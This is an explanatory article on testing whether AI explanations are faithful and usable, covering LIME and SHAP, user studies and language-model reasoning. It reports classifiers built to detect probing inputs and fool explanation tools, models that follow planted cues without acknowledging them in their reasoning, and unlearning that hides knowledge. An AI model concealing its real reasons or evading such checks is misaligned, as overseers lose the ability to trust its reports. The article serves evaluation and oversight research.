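In a known-answer test, researchers build a model whose reasons they already know and check whether the explanation method finds them. The two-object images are one example. For another, Slack and colleagues built a classifier that labelled COMPAS defendants high-risk based only on race. For one defendant, LIME correctly gave race a coefficient of −0.42 and every other input zero.

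This is the only test here that compares an explanation with the right answer. But models with known reasons are usually much simpler than deployed models, and a method that finds one decisive input may miss an interaction among six inputs. A developer could make the test more realistic by retraining a copy of the triage model on data in which, for example, the ambulance service determines the score. If the explanations of that copy don't mention the ambulance service, the same method probably wouldn't reveal a similar fault in the real model.

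### Models built to fool LIME and SHAP

Slack and colleagues then showed that a dishonest developer could hide the racist classifier from LIME and SHAP. These methods learn about a model by feeding it altered records, which often look unlike real ones. The researchers trained a detector to tell the two apart. Their system used the racist classifier for records that looked real and switched to a harmless classifier, based on an irrelevant decoy input, for those that looked altered.

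They did the same with a dataset on crime in US communities, where the hidden input was again race, and with German credit data, where it was gender. The table shows the results with one decoy input.

| Dataset | Decoy replaced the sensitive input at the top: LIME | SHAP | Decisions matching the biased classifier: LIME attack | SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
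| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

The attack almost always fooled LIME. SHAP was harder to fool, especially when the attack used two decoys. In that case, SHAP no longer ranked the sensitive input first for only 67% of COMPAS records and 71% of the crime records. Researchers are still working on defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025).

A reviewer could have caught this fraud without any explanation method. The classifier gave every African American defendant one label and everyone else the other, so a table of its real decisions by race would have exposed it. A subtler bias would be harder to detect this way.

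A milder version of this problem arises even when developers are honest. A model never trains on unrealistic records, so its behaviour on them is largely accidental, but LIME and SHAP explanations still reflect that behaviour.

### What the impossibility results prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are "complete" and "linear", such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The contributions a complete method assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. A linear method treats each input separately whenever the model simply adds up the inputs' separate effects.

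A feature's contribution to a score doesn't show how the score would change if the feature changed. Suppose a triage score depends only on heart rate, the average score is 0.3, and a patient with a heart rate of 120 scores 0.7. A complete method, meaning one whose contributions add up to the difference between the patient's score and the average, must give heart rate a contribution of +0.4. The contribution is the same whether the score rises or falls as heart rate goes above 120, so a nurse can't infer from it that a faster heart rate would raise the score.

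The theorem extends this to complicated models, showing that no way of reading these contributions can be guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the model behaves near an input. The theorem assumes that the inputs can take many values, that the reference data includes values outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the type of model is flexible enough, as most neural networks are. It doesn't apply to linear models.

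"Guaranteed" means for every model of that type, so the theorem doesn't show that SHAP will mislead people about a particular triage model. SHAP values correctly divide up a prediction, but people often use them to answer a different question. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in practice, on eight standard datasets. They propose querying the model directly instead. To find out whether a faster heart rate would raise the score, the developer can change the heart rate and run the model again.

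Rao (2025) proves a more general result in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Let K(f) be the length of the shortest computer program that does exactly what the model f does, and define K(g) the same way for an explanation g. If K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a fixed constant, then g and f must give different outputs for at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also be a program for f, so f couldn't need a longer one.

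The theorem makes some strong assumptions:

- An explanation is something that predicts the model's output for every input. A surrogate decision tree does this, but a SHAP chart for one patient doesn't.
- Simplicity means the length of the shortest program. A short program can be baffling, and people may easily follow a long list of plain rules.
- The model really is complicated. A network with millions of weights might compute something that a short program could also compute, and no general procedure can find the shortest program.

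Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations, and negligible error. This is reasonable if "negligible" means no serious error on any possible input. It doesn't follow for average error, because a single disagreement among a billion inputs would satisfy the theorem. Rao also states that a simpler explanation must have an average error above zero even if the system receives only some of the possible inputs, which is too strong. If a system only ever received one input, a one-line explanation giving the model's answer to it would have no error, however complicated the model was on other inputs.

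### Estimating fidelity on operating inputs

*The Explainability Trilemma* gives the example of a model for retinal scans that behaves strangely only for physically impossible combinations of measurements. A simple explanation could misdescribe the model's behavior for all those combinations and still be accurate for every patient.

Rao gives a mathematical reason for some optimism. Real data often varies in far fewer ways than the number of measurements suggests. If 1,000 measurements vary in only about 10 independent ways, and the model's output changes smoothly, the length of explanation needed for an average error of δ grows roughly like (1/δ)¹⁰ instead of (1/δ)¹⁰⁰⁰. For δ = 0.1, (1/δ)¹⁰ is still ten billion, so this result doesn't guarantee an explanation that a nurse could read. The developer still has to measure fidelity for the actual system.

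To do so, the developer first defines an error, such as the explanation naming a main reason whose removal doesn't lower the score. The next step is to draw n random cases from the system's recent inputs and count the errors. If p̂ is the share of errors in the sample, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit on the true share, p:

p ≤ p̂ + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

The limit holds with probability at least 1 − α, where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With 1,000 patients and 20 errors, p̂ is 2% and the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the developer can claim an error rate below about 6%. With 10,000 patients, the margin falls to 1.2 points. If the sample has no errors, a more exact calculation gives a limit of about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 patients.

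The formula assumes that the developer drew the cases independently and at random, and chose the explanation method and defined what counts as an error beforehand. A developer who tries ten methods on the same sample and reports the best one can't use the formula without adjusting it.

A low overall error rate can also hide a group for whom the explanations are usually wrong. If 20 of the 1,000 patients were pregnant and all 20 wrong explanations were for them, the overall rate would still be 2%. The developer should therefore sample important groups separately, although small samples leave the error rate uncertain. Even if a sample of 50 pregnant patients contained no errors, the true rate for pregnant patients could be almost 6%.

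### Drift and model updates

The error rate applies only to inputs like those in the sample. Suppose the explanations are wrong for 2% of a hospital's patients, and the hospital then takes over a children's clinic. If children now make up 20% of all patients and the explanations are wrong for 40% of them, the overall rate rises to 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 40% = 9.6%, although the model hasn't changed. *The Explainability Trilemma* lists new sensors and deliberate attacks as other possible causes, and recommends monitoring the inputs and having a plan for when they drift.

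Fidelity is easier to monitor than accuracy because the hospital can check an explanation just by running the model again, without waiting for the patient's outcome. It could therefore test a new random sample of explanations every week.

A model update can invalidate the result even if the patients stay the same. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) studied models with two strongly correlated inputs, such as income and the ratio of debt to income in a loan model. Retraining on the same data with a different random seed can reverse which one SHAP ranks higher. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also proved that with such inputs, no ranking can at once match the model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. They checked the proof in Lean, a program for verifying mathematics.

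The proposed remedy is to retrain the model at least 25 times, average the SHAP values and report ties where the feature ranking isn't stable. This makes the ranking much more stable, but the average may not describe the one model that scored a particular patient. For an individual explanation, the developer still has to repeat the fidelity test on each new version of the model.

### The case for readable models

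A developer could avoid most of these tests by using a model that people can read directly, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged in 2019 for high-stakes decisions. As Slack and colleagues summarise the argument, explanations added afterwards aren't necessarily faithful to the model and show correlations instead of the original computation. A points-based triage score avoids this problem because its scoring rules are the explanation.

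Slack and colleagues cite work showing that bias is hard to detect even in a completely transparent model, because a harmless-looking input can stand in for race. Retraining can also change the reasons for a readable model's outputs. Caraker and colleagues find that this problem is most extreme in Lasso, a type of linear model that drops inputs it doesn't need, because Lasso may keep either of two correlated inputs.

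The main objection to readable models is that they may be less accurate. Krishna and colleagues take the common view that complex models often do better, while Rudin argues that the difference is often small when the data consists of meaningful measurements. In Jia and colleagues' ventilator study, the difference in accuracy was substantial. Given one patient who was ready to come off the ventilator and one who wasn't, logistic regression would rank them wrongly about 10 more times in every 100 than the convolutional network, though it still did better than the plain neural network.

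That comparison covers one dataset and one kind of readable model, and a better readable model might have narrowed the gap in accuracy. The gap probably varies a lot between tasks, but a developer can measure it by training a good readable model on the same data. A developer who chooses an opaque model should include this measurement in the assurance case, since a reviewer can't otherwise tell whether the extra accuracy is worth an explanation that is sometimes wrong.

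## Testing whether people can use an explanation

A points-based triage score needs no fidelity test, but a nurse with a long queue might still misread it or go along with a score that is obviously wrong. The developer has to test an explanation with nurses to show that they can use it.

### When a correct explanation doesn't help

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI help, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also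 saw image explanations highlighting what the model had responded to.

| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models' explanations revealed their bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The explanations correctly showed what the models were using, but clinicians still did much worse than they had without AI.

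Jabbour and colleagues' conclusion that the explanations did not mitigate the harm is slightly stronger than their result supports. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may have done nothing or recovered more than half of the loss. A developer therefore couldn't cite this experiment as evidence that such explanations protect clinicians.

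### Why satisfaction is weak evidence

Asking people whether they understood an explanation is much easier than testing whether they did. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood a model after seeing its explanations, but then did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and people also have it about everyday objects such as zips and bicycles until someone asks them to explain how one works.

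In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared people's opinions of explanations with how well they performed with them. Participants judged whether a plate of food exceeded a given percentage of fat, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed four plates it identified as similar. Of the 65 people who saw both, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more. But when the AI's advice was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the ingredient lists and 63% of the time with the similar plates.

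A developer who chose between these designs by survey would have picked the one that left people more exposed to the AI's mistakes. Misleading explanations can also score better in surveys than truthful ones. Buçinca and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

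Even so, many studies still rely on ratings. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of their own understanding and their trust in the AI. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. Neither result shows that people trusted the right predictions. High ratings are therefore only weak evidence that an explanation is usable. Low ratings are a good reason to doubt that it is, since a nurse who finds an explanation confusing will probably stop looking at it.

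### Three types of study

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divide evaluations into three types according to who takes part and what they do:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real users and real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses. The users can do the exact task or a shortened version of it. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the results with how well explanations written by people help with the same task.
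- Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks, usually with lay people. It suits general questions, such as which formats people understand best under severe time pressure.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. The researcher measures a stand-in for usability, such as how few inputs an explanation mentions. This makes sense if earlier experiments have shown that people can use that kind of explanation, or if the method is too immature to try on anyone.

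For a claim about triage nurses, the first type is the strongest evidence, and the third is weak unless someone has already tested similar explanations on similar staff.

Simplified tasks can mislead because they change what people pay attention to. In another experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked 183 people to predict what the food AI would decide, instead of judging the food themselves. Participants were right 64% of the time with both types of explanation, and this time most preferred the similar plates. The researchers suggest that people have to study an AI's explanations to predict its decisions, but can skip them when making their own.

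Asking participants to think aloud may have the same effect. When 11 people thought aloud during the real food task, eight preferred the similar plates, as in the prediction task. Thinking aloud is a good way to find out why a display confuses nurses, but a developer shouldn't use it while measuring how nurses will perform at a busy desk.

### Predicting the model and catching its mistakes

One way to test whether people understand a model is to ask them to predict its output for a new case, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation. In counterfactual simulation, people say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) asks people to pick the most accurate of three models after seeing the models' explanations.

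Someone who can predict a model's output may still not notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The researchers varied whether the model used two or eight of an apartment's features and whether people could see its formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and practically identical predictions, so any differences between groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

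As expected, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model with no formula. On average, people in the study would have done better by adopting the model's predictions.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model greatly overvalued because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The result was the same in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

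The likely reason is information overload. In the fourth experiment, some people saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. A warning such as "few past patients had this combination of signs" might therefore help nurses using the triage model more than a full list of the model's reasons.

The participants were lay people paid a few dollars to estimate apartment prices, so nurses might not make the same mistake. Still, the experiments show that a readable model isn't enough to support a claim that people will catch errors.

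### Relying on the model only when it is right

Accuracy alone can't show whether people rely on a model sensibly. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that accuracy can rise because people tell good advice from bad more reliably, or because they accept more advice overall. Suppose a triage model is right 90% of the time and nurses alone are right 70% of the time. If a persuasive explanation led nurses to accept all of the model's advice, their accuracy would rise to 90%, but they would catch none of its errors.

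Researchers therefore often ask people for an answer before and after they see the model's advice. One measure of how far they move is the weight of advice, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used in their third experiment:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |model's answer − first answer|

A nurse who first rates a patient's urgency at 40, sees a model score of 80 and settles on 60 has a weight of advice of 0.5. This doesn't show whether moving was a good idea, so two further measures separate the cases by who was right:

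- Correct reliance on the AI: when the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, how often the person switched.
- Correct self-reliance: when the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, how often the person kept their answer.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment that used both measures. In it, 306 people judged ten loan applications with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some got only the AI's advice, while others could also explore explanations, including SHAP values and counterfactuals, through a dashboard, a scripted chat or a chat with a language model.

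| What people had | Final accuracy | Correct reliance on the AI | Correct self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Language-model chat | 63% | 0.48 | 0.11 |

People with explanations abandoned far more of their own correct answers than people without them. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed this harm. People who used the language-model chat had the lowest self-reliance, and they also understood the importance of the inputs less well than the other groups with explanations.

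Each participant saw at most three wrong predictions, so individual self-reliance scores are very rough. But the gap between the groups is large and agrees with earlier work. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, with more than 1,500 people, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's decisions even when those decisions were wrong.

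A study that includes only correct AI advice can't detect this problem, because participants who agree blindly will always be right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes such a study, and lists as a limitation that agreeing with wrong advice has different implications.

### Contesting a decision

Patients and loan applicants usually receive a decision rather than decide whether to follow the model, and they may want to challenge it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked.

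Helping people contest a decision is different from helping them get a better result next time. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) notes that advice such as "pay off your other loans" assumes the lender was right to refuse the loan, while someone contesting the refusal believes they would have repaid it. It argues that counterfactuals and LIME are of limited value for contesting a decision. In *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a rejected applicant would need to check that the lender had her data right, test whether changes would alter the outcome, and compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

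These arguments are conceptual, and no trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether explanations help people overturn wrong decisions. Most experiments, including the one by He and colleagues, put participants in the role of decision-maker. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence for any claim that patients or applicants can contest a result.

A developer could test whether people can use an explanation with a fairly simple study. Participants would receive case files containing decisions about them, some based on a planted mistake, such as someone else's missed payment. They would choose whether to appeal and write their grounds, and trained reviewers would rule on the appeals without knowing which participants had seen an explanation. The main result would be the share of wrong decisions overturned. The developer should also count appeals against correct decisions, because an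 explanation that made everyone appeal would help people find mistakes but overwhelm the reviewers.

### Average effects across studies

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments from 27 articles in which people made yes-or-no judgements. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. But they did better than people given AI advice alone by only 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

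Even that may overstate the benefit, because weaker studies reported larger gains. The gain from adding explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The type of explanation made no clear difference.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated review of 420 papers on people working with generative AI, seems more favorable to explanations. It found that people gained more from AI when it provided an explanation. But this finding, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as exploratory, comes from comparing experiments that also differed in their tasks and participants. Haag's analysis is better evidence about explanations because it compares people who had them with people who got only the AI's advice. It doesn't cover open-ended work such as writing, though, where explanations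 might help more.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A developer should therefore also report how the model performs by itself, because nurses using the model might do well but still do worse than the model alone.

Results in medicine are just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counts 13 studies of how explanations affect performance, of which five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that performance got worse. In one experiment covered by *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the saliency map was not statistically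 significant.

A developer therefore can't assume that adding an explanation will help. Some explanations could still work well in some settings despite these averages, so the developer needs to test the particular display.

### A study for the triage model

Suppose the triage developer claims that nurses are more likely to notice a wrong score when they see the explanation. A study to support this claim could work as follows.

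The developer recruits front-desk nurses from several hospitals, including new and night-shift staff, and excludes anyone who helped design the display. A computer randomly assigns them to see either the score alone or the score with its explanation. A third group could see each score with another patient's explanation, to check whether any benefit comes from the explanation's content.

Each nurse assesses 40 past patients, and eight of the model's scores are wrong. The wrong scores should resemble mistakes the model makes, such as underrating older patients with mild symptoms. The developer can also plant wrong explanations beside correct scores to test whether nurses accept explanations without question. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this by shuffling which contributions were shown for which inputs, without telling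 the clinicians, but it used only ten cases.

In the test, nurses get as long per patient as they would at the desk, with the usual interruptions. The time limit matters because explanations take time to read. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people with advice alone took an average of 22 minutes, those with the dashboard took 34 and those with the language-model chat took 62.

The developer shouldn't ask nurses for their own judgement before showing them the score unless the hospital will also do so. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate prices before seeing the model, those who saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. Without these initial judgements, the developer can't calculate correct self-reliance, but can still compare how often each group overrules wrong and correct scores.

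**Pass mark.** Before recruiting anyone, the developer and the reviewer agree what counts as success. For example:

- Nurses with the explanation catch at least 60% of the wrong scores.
- They catch more than the nurses who see only the score, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.
- They overrule correct scores at most five percentage points more often than the nurses who see only the score.

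**Sample size.** If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors caught without and with the explanation, the number of nurses needed in each group, with one planted error per nurse, is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a rise from 50% to 65%, the developer needs about 167 nurses per group. Testing each nurse on eight planted errors reduces this number, but by less than a factor of eight, because a careful nurse will tend to catch several. If results from the same nurse have a correlation of 0.2, the developer multiplies 167 by 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4 and divides by 8, which gives about 50 nurses per group.

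### Cost, small samples and new settings

A study like this is expensive, and Buçinca and colleagues accept that testing every new method on realistic tasks could slow the field down. The 113 lay people recruited for the real food task cost $5 each, or $565 in total. An hour of 100 nurses' time costs far more and takes them away from patients. Large studies of professionals are still possible, since Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 clinicians across 13 states in under a year. A developer can also test early designs on lay people and only the final version on nurses, as long as the lay people make the decisions themselves instead of predicting what the model will decide.

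A small developer may be able to recruit only 20 nurses for a test. A test of that size could reveal a display that nearly everyone misreads, but it is usually too small to detect a modest benefit. The developer could pool participants from several hospitals or make a narrower claim, such as that nurses can find the explanation and say what it means. A non-significant difference would not prove that the explanation does no harm.

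The hardest objection to answer is that results may not carry over to a new setting. In Haag's comparison with AI advice alone, removing five of the 68 estimates eliminated most of the variation between studies that chance could not explain. This suggests that a small average effect is fairly typical, but a developer can't know in advance whether its hospital will be an exception. It is safest to run the study where staff will use the model, and to repeat at least a small version at each hospital with different patients or working practices.

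Even in the right hospital, nurses in a study where one score in five is wrong will probably be more suspicious than nurses who see one bad score a month. Both groups in the study see the same number of errors, so comparing them is still fair, but the 60% catch rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary work. Nurses may also get better at reading the explanations with practice, or stop reading them. A developer could check by repeating the test with simulated patients six months after launch, with far fewer wrong scores.

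## Evidence about language models' reasoning

If the triage developer replaced its scoring model with a language model, the display might read, "This patient should go first because of low oxygen and confusion." That explanation is specific to the patient and takes almost no effort to produce, and nurses would probably understand it if tested, but it could still be false.

Many models write reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model computes each new word from all the text so far, so the answer can depend on the chain of thought but not on an explanation written afterward.

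Even reasoning written before the answer may leave out something important. The model computes each word in layers of numbers, and training mostly rewards correct answers rather than accurate reports of that computation. If developers also grade the reasoning during training, the model may learn to write whatever gets good grades. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary from August 2026, says Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that training had exposed the written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

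### Planting a cue

Researchers usually call the fidelity of written reasoning its faithfulness. In the main test, they ask a model a question, then ask it again with an added cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B," and check whether the reasoning mentions the cue. If the model switches to B, the cue probably caused the switch, and a faithful account should include it.

faithfulness rate = (switches to the cued answer in which the reasoning acknowledges the cue's influence) / (all switches to the cued answer)

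*CRoS* (2026) uses this formula with cues that point to wrong answers, and only on questions that the model answered correctly without the cue, so a switch is unlikely to be an ordinary mistake.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model correctly answers 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. The researchers ask all 200 again with a cue pointing to a wrong option.

| Result with the cue | Questions |
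|---|---|
| Kept the correct answer | 140 |
| Switched to the cued answer, and the reasoning relies on the cue | 20 |
| Switched to the cued answer, and the reasoning mentions the cue but doesn't rely on it | 5 |
| Switched to the cued answer, and the reasoning never mentions the cue | 25 |
| Switched to another wrong answer | 10 |

The model switched to the cued answer 50 times, and in 20 of those cases its reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence, so the faithfulness rate is 40%. Counting any mention of the cue would raise the rate to 50%. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes these cases by labelling each piece of reasoning "not mentioned", "mentioned" or "influential". A remark such as "the user suggests C, but that is wrong" counts only as "mentioned".

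Some switches happen by chance. In the example, ten answers moved to the two wrong options that had no cue, about five to each, so about five of the 50 switches to the cued option were probably also chance. Leaving those out gives 20/45, or 44%. This correction doesn't work when the cue points to the correct answer, because a model that got a question wrong once may get it right the next time without help from the cue.

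The rate is also very uncertain if few answers switch. With 20 acknowledgements in 50 switches, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 54%, but with 2 acknowledgements in 5 switches, it runs from about 5% to 85%.

If a model rarely mentions the cues it follows, that is strong evidence that its stated reasoning leaves out real causes. Frequent mentions are weaker evidence that the reasoning is complete, because a model might mention a conspicuous cue, such as a sentence about a professor, and omit subtler influences that nobody planted. The wording of the cue also matters. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated an earlier test with six kinds of cue and warns that its more explicit wording may have made models more likely both to follow the cues and to mention them.

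### What cue tests have found

In April 2025, Anthropic published results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When the models used a cue, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For more worrying cues, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the cue was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

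The researchers then trained Claude to make more use of its reasoning on hard mathematics and coding problems. Faithfulness rose at first, but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, they rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the cues pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned using the cues in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. In one case, a model argued at length for a wrong answer to a question about cancer risk.

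These were quiz questions that the models could answer without much written reasoning. Anthropic suggested that on harder tasks, a model might have to write down the considerations that determine its answer. This is plausible because a model can notice a cue without writing anything but may need written steps for a long calculation. However, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* argues that someone reading the reasoning can miss a problem even when the model needs that reasoning to reach its answer.

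Researchers repeated the cue test in 2026 on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Every model sometimes switched to a wrong answer because of a cue, although newer Claude models did so less often than those in the 2025 study. Newer models weren't always more faithful. GPT-5's reasoning acknowledged cues fairly often, but the GPT-5.6 models' reasoning rarely did, even though they followed wrong cues at some of the highest rates.

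All thirty models acknowledged wrong cues more often than correct ones. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 after the researchers removed questions that a model could sometimes answer without the cue. A developer who tests only wrong cues could therefore overestimate how often the reasoning reveals a shortcut that gives the right answer.

The exact rates are less trustworthy than the pattern. Another language model decides whether each piece of reasoning acknowledges the cue, and an older judge model rated the same transcripts as much less faithful than a newer one did. For the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models, outsiders can read only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit a cue that the original mentioned. The researchers also could not reproduce the 2025 figures for R1, which followed wrong cues far less often in their tests.

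A different approach measures which steps of the reasoning affect the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares the steps that look important with those that affect the answer. In 100 examples with a cue towards a particular answer, the model switched to that answer in 58, already had it in 37 and kept a different one in five. Adding the cue sharply reduced the number of steps that affected the answer, even when the model's answer already matched the cue. A reader could therefore follow a sensible chain of steps that had little effect on the answer.

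### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study the model's internal activity instead of its written account. They look for features, patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a place name or a medical sign. A feature that is active whenever the model gives a certain answer may be correlated with that answer without causing it. To test whether the feature has an effect, researchers switch it off or strengthen it and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

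Suppose the triage developer finds a feature that responds to the name of the ambulance service. Switching it off changes which patient goes first, while switching off unrelated features of similar strength does not. If the written reasons mention only oxygen and confusion, the developer has strong evidence that those reasons are incomplete. A test of the written text alone would have found this only if someone had thought to vary the ambulance service.

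Most researchers had given up looking for features in single neurons, the model's basic computing units, because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In a well-known example, which Cammarata's essay (below) revisits, one neuron in an image model became active for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field gave up too soon. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles". Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. The new percentages depend on what counts as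 one job and how much weak activity is included, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reported related results from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's computation as well as what activates it:

neuron's contribution = activation × a fixed vector

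The vector is a list of numbers that stays the same in every context, and the activation sets how strongly the neuron adds it. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Someone who saw only the texts that activate it might think it had two unrelated functions. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's broad view but measures something different from the 90% figure.

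A description of a neuron is better evidence if it predicts what the neuron will do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Given a neuron's description, another language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test because random text is usually about something else. In a harder test, they switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activity with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

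Understanding a model's individual neurons is not enough to explain its answer. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Someone who understood each of these neurons would still have to explain how they worked together, and a nurse could not use the full list.

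Analysis of internals is also better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. If researchers find no feature for deceiving users, such a feature may still be among the parts they can't yet explain. In a model with a million neurons, 2–4% of the poles would be 40,000 to 80,000. Most of this work uses models with public weights. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, thinks at least some of it should carry over to the leading companies' unpublished designs, but nobody outside those companies can check.

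Even so, this kind of analysis can reveal things that ordinary tests miss. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who only asked the model questions could have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models, although neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained to do so.

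### Risk reports and system cards

AI companies publish some of this evidence in system cards, which describe a model and its test results at release, and in longer risk reports. The goal is usually safety, so safety teams or reviewers read the model's reasoning as evidence about what the model might do.

Readers who rely on system cards can wrongly conclude that a useful test is unavailable. In its card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that the model used planted clues much less than earlier models and "in some settings essentially not at all". In later cards, it described tests based on such clues as unworkable on its recent models. But in the 2026 tests on thirty models, recent Claude models still followed the clues often enough to measure.

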